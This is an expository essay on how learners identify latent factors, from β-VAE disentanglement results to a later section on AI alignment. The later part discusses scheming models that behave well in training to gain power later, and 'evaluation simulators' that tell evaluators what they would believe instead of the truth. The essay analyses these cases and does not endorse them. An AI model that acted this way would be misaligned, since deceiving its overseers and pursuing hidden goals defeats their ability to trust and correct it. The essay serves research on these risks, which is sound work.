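The bias towards local principal components recovers the true factors only if they happen to lie along those components. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested whether the success of VAEs depended on this alignment. They trained β-VAEs repeatedly on the same pictures and kept the most and least disentangled models. They then trained another network to alter each picture slightly, without changing its factors, so that the entangled code became easier to decode and the disentangled code harder. Finally, they trained new models on the altered pictures and, as a control, on pictures with random noise of the same maximum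 size.

The table gives the Mutual Information Gap, one of the scores from the 12,000-model study, averaged over ten random seeds. Higher scores mean better disentanglement.

| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Random noise | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
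| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL (not a VAE) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, a set of simple three-dimensional scenes, the alterations ruined the results of all four VAEs, while random noise did no harm. The results on dSprites are less clear, because noise lowered the scores there too, and FactorVAE did worse with noise than with the targeted alterations. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hid factors that have little effect on the picture, such as a shape's orientation.

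SlowVAE and PCL (permutation contrastive learning) both use the order of pictures in time, which in theory can make the factors identifiable. SlowVAE's score still fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on Shapes3D, while PCL's hardly changed. SlowVAE apparently relied more on the local structure of the pictures than on their order. So even if an assumption provably makes the factors identifiable, a trained network may not use it.

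### A side variable that shifts the factors

Suppose every photograph of a street comes with the hour when someone took it. Traffic and daylight are related over the whole day, but they might be independent within any one hour. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that such a side variable can make factors identifiable. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the side variable, they assume that

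$$p(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{u}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \mathbf{u}),$$

so the $n$ factors are independent once we know $\mathbf{u}$. The side variable could also be a class label or an earlier observation in a sequence.

The entangling function in the impossibility proof has to preserve only one distribution. If the learner also observes a side variable, such as the hour of the day, a rival set of factors has to be independent at every hour. Traffic and daylight have different distributions at noon and at midnight, so mixtures of them that are independent of each other at noon will usually not be independent at midnight.

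The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues requires the factors' distributions to differ enough across values of $\mathbf{u}$. Each factor's distribution must belong to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution, with $k$ parameters that depend on $\mathbf{u}$. For $n$ factors, there must be $nk + 1$ values of $\mathbf{u}$ for which the differences between the parameters at one value and at each of the others form an invertible matrix. Five normal factors whose means and variances both change would need 11 values. Different combinations of factors must also produce different observations, apart from noise.

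These conditions determine the factors up to a transformation of each one and a linear mixture of the results. When $k$ is at least 2, some smoothness conditions also rule out the mixture, so only the order and scale of the factors remain undetermined.

The method fails if the factors are normal and the side variable changes only their means. If two such factors, each with a standard deviation of 1, are plotted against each other, each hour gives a round cloud of points with its own centre. A rotation moves the centres but leaves the clouds round, so the rotated factors are just as independent as the originals. If the hour also changes the spread of one factor but not the other, some clouds are ovals aligned with the axes. Most rotations tilt these ovals, which makes the rotated factors correlated.

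Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method, iVAE, on artificial time series with five factors and 40 segments, using the segment number as the side variable. The correlation between recovered and true factors averaged more than 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed. An older method, time-contrastive learning, trains a network to predict which segment an observation came from. It failed when a single observed quantity was enough to identify the segment, since the network could predict correctly without separating the factors.

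The published paper also claimed a proof for discrete observations, such as counts or categories. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, though their experiments suggest that factors can be recovered from discrete observations too.

### Pairs that share some factors

In two successive frames of a video of a robot arm, only some of the joints will have moved. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs can identify the factors even if nobody knows which ones changed.

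Their model generates the first picture from random values of $d$ factors. It then picks $k$ of the factors at random, draws new values for them, and generates the second picture. The learner needs to know $k$, but not which factors changed. The proof assumes that the factors are continuous and independent, that they determine the picture through a smooth function with a smooth inverse, and that the learner has unlimited data.

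It also requires enough variety in which factors the pairs share. For every factor, it must be possible to draw two pairs whose shared factors have only that one in common. Suppose the factors are a disc's position, brightness and size. If one pair shares position and brightness, and another shares position and size, the overlap is position alone. But if position and brightness always change together or stay the same together, a learner cannot use the pairs to separate them. It could mix the two with the function from the impossibility proof, and every pair would still have the same probability.

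When these conditions hold, any model that fits the pairs perfectly must be disentangled, up to the order of the factors and a rescaling of each one. The two programs for drawing a disc show why. One uses position and brightness, and the other uses mixtures of them. Moving the disc without changing its brightness changes both mixtures, so two pictures that share only brightness share neither mixture. The programs would therefore produce different pairs, and a learner could tell them apart from pairs, though not from single pictures.

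In practice, $k$ may vary and the learner may not know it. Locatello and colleagues therefore compare the codes of the two pictures part by part. If the difference in a part is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, they treat that part as shared and replace its two values with an average. This rule assumes that at least one factor has stayed the same, and it isn't guaranteed to work in general. But they trained over 15,000 models on five data sets, including one of photographs of a real robot, and found that the models reliably learned disentangled representations. They could also choose good models without labels, which had not been possible in the earlier study of 12,000 models.

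### Conditions on how factors act

Another approach uses only single, unlabelled observations but restricts how factors can affect them. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that different factors have orthogonal effects:

$$\sum_{m} \frac{\partial x_m}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial x_m}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{whenever } i \neq j,$$

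where each $x_m$ is one number in the observation, such as the brightness of a pixel. A small change in one factor changes each pixel by some amount. If you multiply the changes due to two factors at each pixel and add up the products, the total must be zero. This is the same local orthogonality that VAEs favour by accident. A further technical condition rules out effects that appear only when several factors change together.

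Take a disc with soft edges on a black background. Moving it slightly to the right brightens the pixels at its right edge and darkens those at its left edge by the same amounts. Making it brighter raises both edges equally, so the products cancel. In the program that uses mixtures, each number changes both position and brightness, and the products do not generally cancel. The assumption therefore excludes that program, and position and brightness are left. (The disc must never become completely dark, because its position would then have no effect.)

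Assuming that factors have orthogonal effects is not enough to recover them if they may depend on each other. Someone could describe a ball's place on a field by its distances along two sides, or by its distance and direction from one corner. The factors in both descriptions have orthogonal effects, since moving the ball directly away from the corner is perpendicular to moving it around the corner. Simon and colleagues point out that if the observations count as possible factors, and may depend on each other in any way, then every data set has a perfect explanation that reveals nothing about its structure.

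They therefore assume that each factor has a bounded range and that every combination of values within those ranges can occur. On a rectangular field, any distance along one side can occur with any distance along the other. Distance and direction from a corner don't meet this assumption, because the largest distance is possible in only one direction. On a bend in a running track, distance and direction from the centre of the bend would meet it instead, so which factors qualify depends on where the ball can go.

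Factors can be strongly correlated and still meet this requirement. Every combination of two factors' values can still occur if the factors match 90 per cent of the time, but not if they always match. Temperature and altitude are correlated, for example, but a heated room on a mountain is high in both. A real data set might contain no such rooms, and it would then fail the requirement even though the world meets it.

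Under both assumptions, Simon and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling, even if they are dependent. They trained 720 networks on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, some with a penalty for non-orthogonal effects and some without. All fitted the data about equally well, but only those with the penalty recovered the factors, often almost perfectly. They built the data to satisfy their assumptions, so the experiment supports the mathematics but cannot show how often real data satisfy those assumptions.

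They also removed a β-VAE's bias towards orthogonality while keeping its pressure towards independence. The average Mutual Information Gap fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on Shapes3D and from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites, which supports Rolínek and colleagues' explanation.

### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

The result of Simon and colleagues is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they write that it "directly challenges the widely accepted impossibility result". The theorem allows any function from factors to observations, and Simon and colleagues avoid its conclusion by requiring the factors to have orthogonal effects. Mixing the factors usually destroys orthogonality, so this requirement rules out the rival solutions constructed in the theorem. Their method is unsupervised because it needs no labels, but it still relies on orthogonality, which they themselves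 describe as an inductive bias.

The data cannot confirm that this bias is correct, because the method would recover position and brightness even if the program with mixtures had drawn the discs. Simon and colleagues accept this and say that orthogonality is part of what they mean by a meaningful factor, not a property to check in a data set.

That definition excludes some factors that most people would consider separate. Enlarging a soft-edged disc brightens the pixels around its edge, and so does making the disc brighter. Multiplying the two changes at each of these pixels gives a positive number, and no other pixel gives a negative one to cancel it, so the effects of size and brightness are not orthogonal.

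*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) obtains identifiability without labels from different assumptions. It assumes that the factors follow a mixture of normal distributions, as if the data came from several unlabelled settings. It also assumes that the function producing the observations is piecewise affine, meaning it applies a different linear rule, plus a constant, in each region of its input. Many common neural networks compute such functions.

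Wu then needs three conditions:

- No linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, maps the mixture of distributions onto itself.
- Each rule has a boundary, visible in the observations, where it alone starts or stops applying.
- No two combinations of a rule and a component of the mixture produce the same distribution of observations.

These conditions determine the factors' distribution and the function up to one overall linear transformation and a shift, which could still leave the factors mixed. To separate them, Wu also has to assume that they are independent within each component of the mixture. Two unlabelled components can be enough, whereas Khemakhem and colleagues need more than $2n$ labelled settings for $n$ normal factors. Wu's result also allows different values of the factors to produce the same observation, although one then can't always recover the values behind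 a particular observation. Wu presents this as replacing some assumptions with others. The proof treats the distribution of observations as known exactly, so it gives no guarantee for a finite data set.

Wu compares this with Matthes and colleagues (2025), who restrict how factors interact in a smooth function. They require only that different factor values produce different observations within a small region, so they study disentanglement within such regions.

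### Correlated factors

The data sets in the 12,000-model study had independent factors by design, but real factors are often correlated. For example, taller people tend to have longer feet, although we can imagine a tall person with small feet. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when a model assumes that factors are independent but they are correlated in the data.

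They proved that such a model can fit the data perfectly only if its representation is entangled. If a disentangled model has one number for height and another for foot length, and treats them as independent, it will generate too many tall people with small feet. In the setting of Träuble and colleagues, the model's average log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\mathbf{c}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\mathbf{c})\big),$$

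where $p^*(\mathbf{c})$ is the true distribution of the factors and $p_\theta(\mathbf{c})$ is the distribution that the model implies for them. This quantity is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In a disentangled model with independent parts, $p_\theta(\mathbf{c})$ is a product of separate distributions. Since the true distribution is not, the shortfall must be greater than zero.

For example, suppose height and foot length are normally distributed, and we rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their correlation is $\rho$, the best disentangled model falls short by $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - \rho^2)$ per person, which is about 0.83 when $\rho = 0.9$. An entangled model can avoid this shortfall by using their sum and difference, which are independent. The sum measures overall size, and the difference measures whether the feet are long for the person's height.

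When the true factors are independent, entangled solutions fit the data as well as disentangled ones. When the factors are correlated but the model assumes independence, entangled solutions fit better, so more data would favour them more strongly. A model that allows dependent factors avoids this bias but needs some other assumption to identify the factors.

Träuble and colleagues tested this with 4,260 models. They trained the six VAE methods from the earlier study on pictures in which one pair of factors was correlated. They measured entanglement by how strongly the two factors depended on the same parts of the code. A higher score means the factors are harder to separate.

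| Data set and correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Typical score of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and much smaller on the other two sets. With strong correlations, as in the example of height and foot length, one part of the code typically followed the main trend, in which size and angle increased together, and another followed departures from it. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal the problem.

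A model that entangles two factors can still handle new combinations of them. Träuble and colleagues gave one such Shapes3D model pictures of large objects at small angles, a combination that never appeared in training. The model encoded and redrew them correctly. In its code, the contours for size and angle formed a slanted grid, and the new pictures extended that grid in the right way.

A few labels removed much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues took trained models, found the two parts of the code that mixed size and angle, and used linear regression to predict the true factors from them. They then replaced those parts with the predictions. With 100 labelled pictures, about 0.02 per cent of the data set, the entanglement score for the strongest correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000, it fell only to 0.15. For the medium correlation, 100 labels reduced the score from 0.26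 to 0.10, close to the score for uncorrelated pairs. The correction sometimes failed when the mixture involved more than two parts of the code, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order. A nonlinear predictor helped in some of these cases.

Pairs of pictures worked even better. Träuble and colleagues used the method of Locatello and colleagues with pairs that differed in only one factor. They kept the correlation within the pairs, so a change in size or angle was usually small. The models still often became perfectly disentangled on Shapes3D, even with the strongest correlation. The proof for pairs assumes independent factors, so it does not guarantee this result.

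### Factors that never vary separately

Most of these remedies need variation or structure that distinguishes the factors. A side variable has to affect the factors differently, pairs have to hold different factors constant, and the result of Simon and colleagues requires every combination of factor values to occur. If foot length were always exactly 15 per cent of height, no two pictures could match in one and differ in the other, and most combinations would never occur. Labels from the same data would not help, because anything in a picture that predicted height would predict foot length equally well. The data would contain only one factor, size. To separate it into two, a learner would need evidence from elsewhere, such as pictures of people with different proportions.

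## The view that training fixes capabilities and leaves the goal open

On this view, training on behaviour determines an agent's capabilities much more tightly than its goal. An incapable agent scores badly whatever its goal is. A chess program that can't see two moves ahead will lose whether its goal is to win or to impress a spectator, so training on results builds chess skill in either case. But once the program plays well, both goals may lead to the same moves, and then training on results can't favour one over the other.

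Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a mechanism for this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. If a system has a wrong belief about the world, its predictions fail, its score drops and gradient descent corrects the error. Questions about what the world is like have roughly one right answer, so this correction pushes very different systems towards the same beliefs. Training doesn't correct goals in the same way, because a goal that agrees with the intended one in every training case doesn't lower the system's score, even if it departs from the intended goal elsewhere. Yudkowsky adds that capability has a fairly simple core, which explains why general intelligence exists at all, and that alignment has no such core.

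His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it produced people who can travel to the Moon but mostly don't try to have as many children as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI trained to paint a barn red might care about smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving looks or a mixture of these. They also asked more than 1,500 people online whether they would pay a dollar for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes. Genetically, that equals about 21,739 children, yet 48.9 per cent said no. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing". Evolution is also only one case, and it selected whole genomes, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network's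 parameters directly.

The impossibility theorem for disentanglement is a precedent for this view. Pictures of the disc alone don't determine whether a learner represents it by position and brightness or by two mixtures of them. Similarly, if two goals would lead to the same actions throughout training, the training data don't determine whether the learner acquires the intended one. Either the learner must have some bias towards that goal, or the developers need another kind of evidence.

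### Carlsmith's reply to the overfitting argument

Belrose and Pope argued that the reasoning behind the counting argument would also predict that neural networks overfit. Carlsmith replied that this claim could mean two things.

Reasoning from the number of possibilities failed for overfitting, which could mean that it no longer deserves trust. Carlsmith disagrees. He thinks it was sensible to give overfitting substantial weight before seeing any evidence, and that the evidence about overfitting need not change one's mind about scheming. To explain why, he extends his restaurant example. Bob's town now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, along with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. If someone guesses that Bob went to the cinema, then learns that he played golf because he prefers it, they have little reason to change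 their guess about where he ate.

Alternatively, the fact that networks generalize could be positive evidence that SGD disfavours schemers. This would be like learning that Bob, in another city, went out of his way to find Mexican food. Carlsmith finds this more interesting, but asks which property generalizing networks have and schemers lack. Consistency between training and test data doesn't distinguish them, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Simplicity is a more obvious candidate, but it might favour schemers, because their goals can be simpler than the intended one. Carlsmith considers that argument weak, since a schemer also has to do extra reasoning. He accepts that good evidence about SGD's biases would quickly outweigh a counting argument, since counting arguments make sense only when there is little other evidence.

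The golf example depends on Bob's taste in leisure being a poor guide to his taste in food. A network's skills and goals may be more closely connected, because the same optimizer produces both by adjusting the same parameters. Still, anyone who infers from generalization that schemers are unlikely has to explain that connection, which is what Carlsmith is asking for when he asks about the missing property.

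### Counting functions or algorithms

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made counting arguments himself, raised a different objection, that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the algorithms that compute them. Many programs compute the same function. For example, a short program for addition still computes addition after one appends any amount of code that does nothing.

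Among programs of a fixed length, each additional bit that the task requires halves the number of ways to fill the rest. In the four-digit addition experiment, a program that stores all 992 training answers separately needs about 14,000 bits. If a program for addition needs 1,000 bits, and the fixed length is large enough for both, programs that add outnumber those that memorize by roughly $2^{13{,}000}$ to one. If we count algorithms, we should therefore expect the learner to generalize, so the failure of the overfitting argument doesn't discredit this kind of counting.

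A count of algorithms might still favour schemers. Suppose all capable agents share the same planning code and differ only in a passage that describes their goal. If the intended goal takes 200 bits to specify, only one of the $2^{200}$ possible settings of those bits specifies it, and many of the others may describe goals that scheming would help achieve. But this assumes that the goal has its own passage of code. The count would also have to include any extra code a schemer needs to scheme.

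Belrose replied that the counting argument was most naturally about functions, and that versions about programs or parameters were weaker. Results about abstract programs need not apply to gradient descent. The claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than non-schemers is empirical and could easily be false. Belrose asked for a calculation based on the *neural network Gaussian process*, a mathematical description of very wide networks with random parameters. Hubinger agreed that this was the right sort of calculation but said it was hard to get from such low-level properties to something like deception. Neither offered such a calculation. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* later raised the same problem, objecting that counting arguments are invalid unless they rest on an account of which networks training tends to produce.

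Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure part of what such an account would need. They estimated how much of the parameter space around a trained network contains networks that behave almost identically. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance of randomly drawing parameters in that region was about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. They also compared two image classifiers, one deliberately trained to do badly on held-out pictures. The region around the bad classifier was smaller, which fits the idea that networks generalize because simple, general solutions take up more of the space.

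These results support counting parameter settings instead of functions, although Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. The results don't show whether schemers take up more or less of parameter space than non-schemers, since neither classifier was an agent with a goal. Scherlis and Belrose hope the method will eventually help detect scheming.

### A formal version of the view

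*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest formal result. The paper is about how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot check.

One example is a weather reporter, a system that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about these measurements. They have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't reward answers about sunshine for being true. They can at most reward answers that match their own best guess.

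Friedl and colleagues define an *agent* as a rule that supplies a policy for any conditions, such as a hotter country or a broken instrument. A policy determines which answer to give to each question and weather report. An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under all conditions. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", the agent learns of this, and its reward depends on the actual wind. A robustly capable agent will then ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements and its general knowledge.

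A *training strategy* has three parts: a reward function that uses only what the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data under the conditions available to them, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. An agent is robustly capable *on $\mathcal{S}$*, the set of conditions available in training, if its policy is optimal under each of those conditions, however it behaves elsewhere.

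*Goal-environment ambiguity* means that two reward functions, $U$ and $\tilde{U}$, have the same optimal policies throughout training:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

$\sigma$ stands for the conditions and $\pi$ for a policy. The two functions *substantially diverge* if, under some conditions, every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly by $U$. Such conditions provide a *distinguishing situation*, in which goals that agreed throughout training require different actions.

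Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma about *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays capable under new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. Suppose a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$ with respect to $U$. If training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$, the strategy may output an agent whose goal misgeneralizes.

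The proof considers an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ perfectly under all conditions. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also optimal for $U$, so the strategy may output this agent. But under some conditions outside training, the agent does very badly by $U$ because it pursues $\tilde{U}$ skilfully.

The main theorem applies this to honesty. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. Suppose the reward depends on the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

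For the weather reporter, suppose the wind gauge always worked in training but jams afterwards, and the agent knows this but the evaluator doesn't. Asked about the wind on a stormy day, an honest agent will say it is windy, and an evaluation simulator will say there is no wind. Both agents understand the weather equally well, and they gave identical answers in training. The developers could add jammed gauges to the training data, but the theorem would still apply if the evaluator made mistakes under any other conditions.

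The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. An honest agent would lose reward whenever the evaluator was wrong, so training selects the wrong goal instead of leaving the goal open.

The other half of the view, that training determines capabilities, also has some formal support. Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. It shows that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that is close to robustly capable under all conditions must have a nearly correct model of how its environment works. The theorem takes the agent's reward function as given. It also assumes that the agent's decision affects its reward without changing the rest of the environment.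 A schemer would violate this assumption, since it behaves well in order to gain power later.

An evaluation simulator isn't necessarily a schemer either, because its only goal might be to match the evaluator's answers. The lemma is more general and could cover a schemer, but only if the schemer's goal calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal throughout training.

### What "may" leaves open

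Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy of this kind is certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem allows for a strategy that succeeds in 999 runs out of 1,000. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that several goals can be consistent with the same training rewards and that inductive biases determine which of them generalize. It still rates undesirable long-term goals arising in this way as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on those biases and on how people use the system.

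The theorem also assumes indifference, which Friedl and colleagues did not establish for gradient descent. They call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could output either. Gradient descent could therefore reliably produce honest agents and still count as indifferent until the developers found this out. So the theorem can show that developers lack a guarantee, but not that they should expect failure.

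It is also difficult to use the lemma to separate goals from capabilities. Consider an agent that answers perfectly under the training conditions and at random under all others. It is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$, so a strategy that may output *any* such agent may output this one too. The premise that allows the wrong goal therefore also allows the kind of failure that the overfitting argument wrongly predicted. In practice, inductive biases usually prevent that failure. For the view to hold, those biases must be strong enough to produce general competence but too weak, or wrongly directed, to produce the intended goal. The lemma gives no reason to expect this difference, though Yudkowsky's claim that capability, unlike alignment, has a simple core would give one.

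Training can also affect properties that the reward function leaves out. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with a simple simulated policy that chooses among actions of different quality. The reward depended only on quality, but the actions also had a trait that tended to accompany either high or low quality. Training made the trait more common when it accompanied high quality and rarer when it accompanied low quality.

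Training leaves open which of two goals an agent learns only if both goals lead to equally good performance throughout training, as well as the same behaviour at the end. An agent that wants paperclips has no reason to collect gold coins until it understands that it is in training and that a good score will help it later. Before that, an agent that wants coins should score better. Training would therefore favour the intended goal if goals form early, but not if they form after the agent can scheme.

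Biases could also work against the intended goal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that satisfies the developers on most training examples might be simpler for a network to learn. If so, the problem would be worse than if training were indifferent between goals.

In *Summing up Scheming AIs (Section 5)*, Carlsmith supposes that advanced models have goals and understand their situation, that many goals would lead to scheming, and that schemers would do nearly as well as possible in training. He then asks what positive reason anyone would have to assume that training had produced something other than a schemer. High scores would not be sufficient, because he has supposed that schemers get them too. Either evidence that SGD favours the intended goal or a way to inspect the goal directly would be sufficient.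 Friedl and colleagues suggest looking for a way to inspect goals, using tools that examine a network's internal workings to give feedback during training. Their impossibility result covers only strategies that depend on behaviour.

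## The view that a separate goal component would need its own explanation

Counting programs that differ only in the code for their goal assumes that agents have a *goal component*, a part that sets what an agent pursues and could change without affecting its capabilities. Some critics of the counting argument object that agents with very different internal organizations could behave identically in training, and that having a goal component is only one possibility. Anyone who expects training to produce a goal component should therefore explain why a learner would develop one rather than some other organization.

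People who hold this view can also cite the impossibility theorem, which implies that data alone don't lead a learner to separate factors. If this also applies to an agent's goals and capabilities, a clean split between them needs an explanation as much as a correct goal does. Someone who cites the theorem to argue that training doesn't determine an agent's goals therefore can't assume the split without explaining it.

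The theorem doesn't show that separation is unlikely. VAEs often separate factors by accident, and training could produce a separate goal component in a similar way. To show that this is unlikely, critics need evidence about what real learners tend to learn. Their main argument is that separation takes extra resources.

### Carlsmith's goal slot

The term "goal slot" comes from a passage by Carlsmith that Belrose and Pope quote. He writes that "some analyses of schemers talk as though the model has" a goal-achieving engine cleanly separable from its goal slot. On this view, the engine consists of the model's knowledge of the world, ability to plan and other skills. If someone changes the goal in the slot, the engine will be "immediately and smoothly repurposed" to pursue the new one.

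Carlsmith is describing how other people talk, and in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* he calls it a very open question how far real networks have this structure. An agent with it is *cleanly* goal-directed. In a *messy* agent, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires, so it is hard to tell where the goals end and the skills begin. Carlsmith thinks the difference is a matter of degree and that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can plan almost any task that someone describes to them, but they also take a cookie from a jar without having decided to.

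Several arguments about scheming depend on how cleanly a model's goals separate from its capabilities. If a model has a separate goal component, a small change to its parameters might turn it into a schemer, and all its skills would immediately serve the new goal. Without that component, the same change might involve reworking many habits and patterns of attention, which is harder for SGD to do in small steps. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about the idea that goals "crystallize". On this view, once a model explicitly pursues reward, changing its goal can't earn it more reward, so further training improves only its capabilities. This makes most sense if goals and capabilities are separate.

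A messy schemer might also score worse in training than a model that cares about its task. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work itself. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would slow him down. But Carlsmith points out that some spies do good work for governments they despise, so the handicap may be small.

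Scheming may also require a cleaner split between goals and capabilities than the training tasks do. An assistant that answers short requests could get much of its reward through good habits. A schemer has to behave well because it calculates that this will lead to power, and be ready to stop when the calculation changes. Predicting a schemer can therefore mean predicting more internal structure than the model needs for its tasks.

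### What a count of goals assumes

Belrose and Pope discuss goal slots because one could use them to defend the counting argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested assigning equal probabilities only to possibilities at the most fundamental level of explanation. If an agent's goal explains its behaviour, we could then treat all goals as equally likely, but not all behaviours. That would protect the counting argument from the overfitting parody, which counts behaviours instead of goals. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's principle and also argue that goals would not be fundamental in the way this defence requires. Their wider position, goal reductionism, is that talk of goals is only a way to describe patterns of behaviour.

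*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to criticise the choice of what to count. Suppose we draw a random straight line between two points on a circle. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the two end points at random, 1/2 if we choose a random distance from the centre along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Likewise, a count of goals reduces a complicated mind to a point in a space of possible goals, and the result depends on which space we use.

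One reader replied that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any such space. The author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but that the evidence is weaker the further the counting is from how developers train AI.

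### The cost of separation

Belrose and Pope argue that SGD is unlikely to produce goal slots because they are inefficient. They say that training a whole network for a particular task usually works better than building it from separately trained, reusable modules. This is only indirect evidence, since a network trained as a whole can still develop separate parts.

Their more general argument comes from Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive*, which discusses the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. This could mean that engineers could build an agent for any goal they liked, or that a single agent could switch between arbitrary goals while running. Millidge's argument is only about agents that can switch, as an agent with a goal slot could.

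In a fully separated agent, a world model predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function ranks those consequences, and a planner searches for the best plan. Engineers can replace any of these parts without changing the others. But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation. Many reinforcement learning systems instead learn directly which action to take, or how valuable each action is. They can then choose actions much faster, but what they learn depends on their reward function and may be useless for a different one.

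Separation also requires more knowledge. An agent that is ready for any goal has to learn and keep information that its present goal never uses. A network that learns only from reward can ignore whatever doesn't affect that reward, but it can't recover what it ignored if its goal later changes.

A device that guides a car through Manhattan could store a single route as a list of 30 turns. A second device could instead store a map of the whole street network and a program that searches the map for routes. According to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), the network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 connections between them. If the car makes only one trip, almost all of the map is wasted.

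The device with the map has a goal component, as a satellite navigation system does. The device with the list has none, because its destination is wherever the list ends. Changing that destination means replacing the list, which is the only information the device has for getting around.

Research on *reward-free exploration* has put numbers on one part of this cost. An agent explores an environment before anyone gives it a reward function. It then has to be able to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function at all. Suppose the environment has $S$ states and $A$ possible actions, each attempt lasts $H$ steps, and the policy's expected reward may be at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved that, in the worst case, the number of attempts the agent needs grows at least in proportion to

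$$\frac{S^2 A H^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proved a higher bound, with $H^3$ instead of $H^2$, for environments whose rules can change from step to step. It also covered an easier task, in which the reward function comes from a limited class. The main term for this task is proportional to $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states, this is about 1,000 times smaller. A second term still contains $S^2$, so the reduction is this large only when $\epsilon$ is very small.

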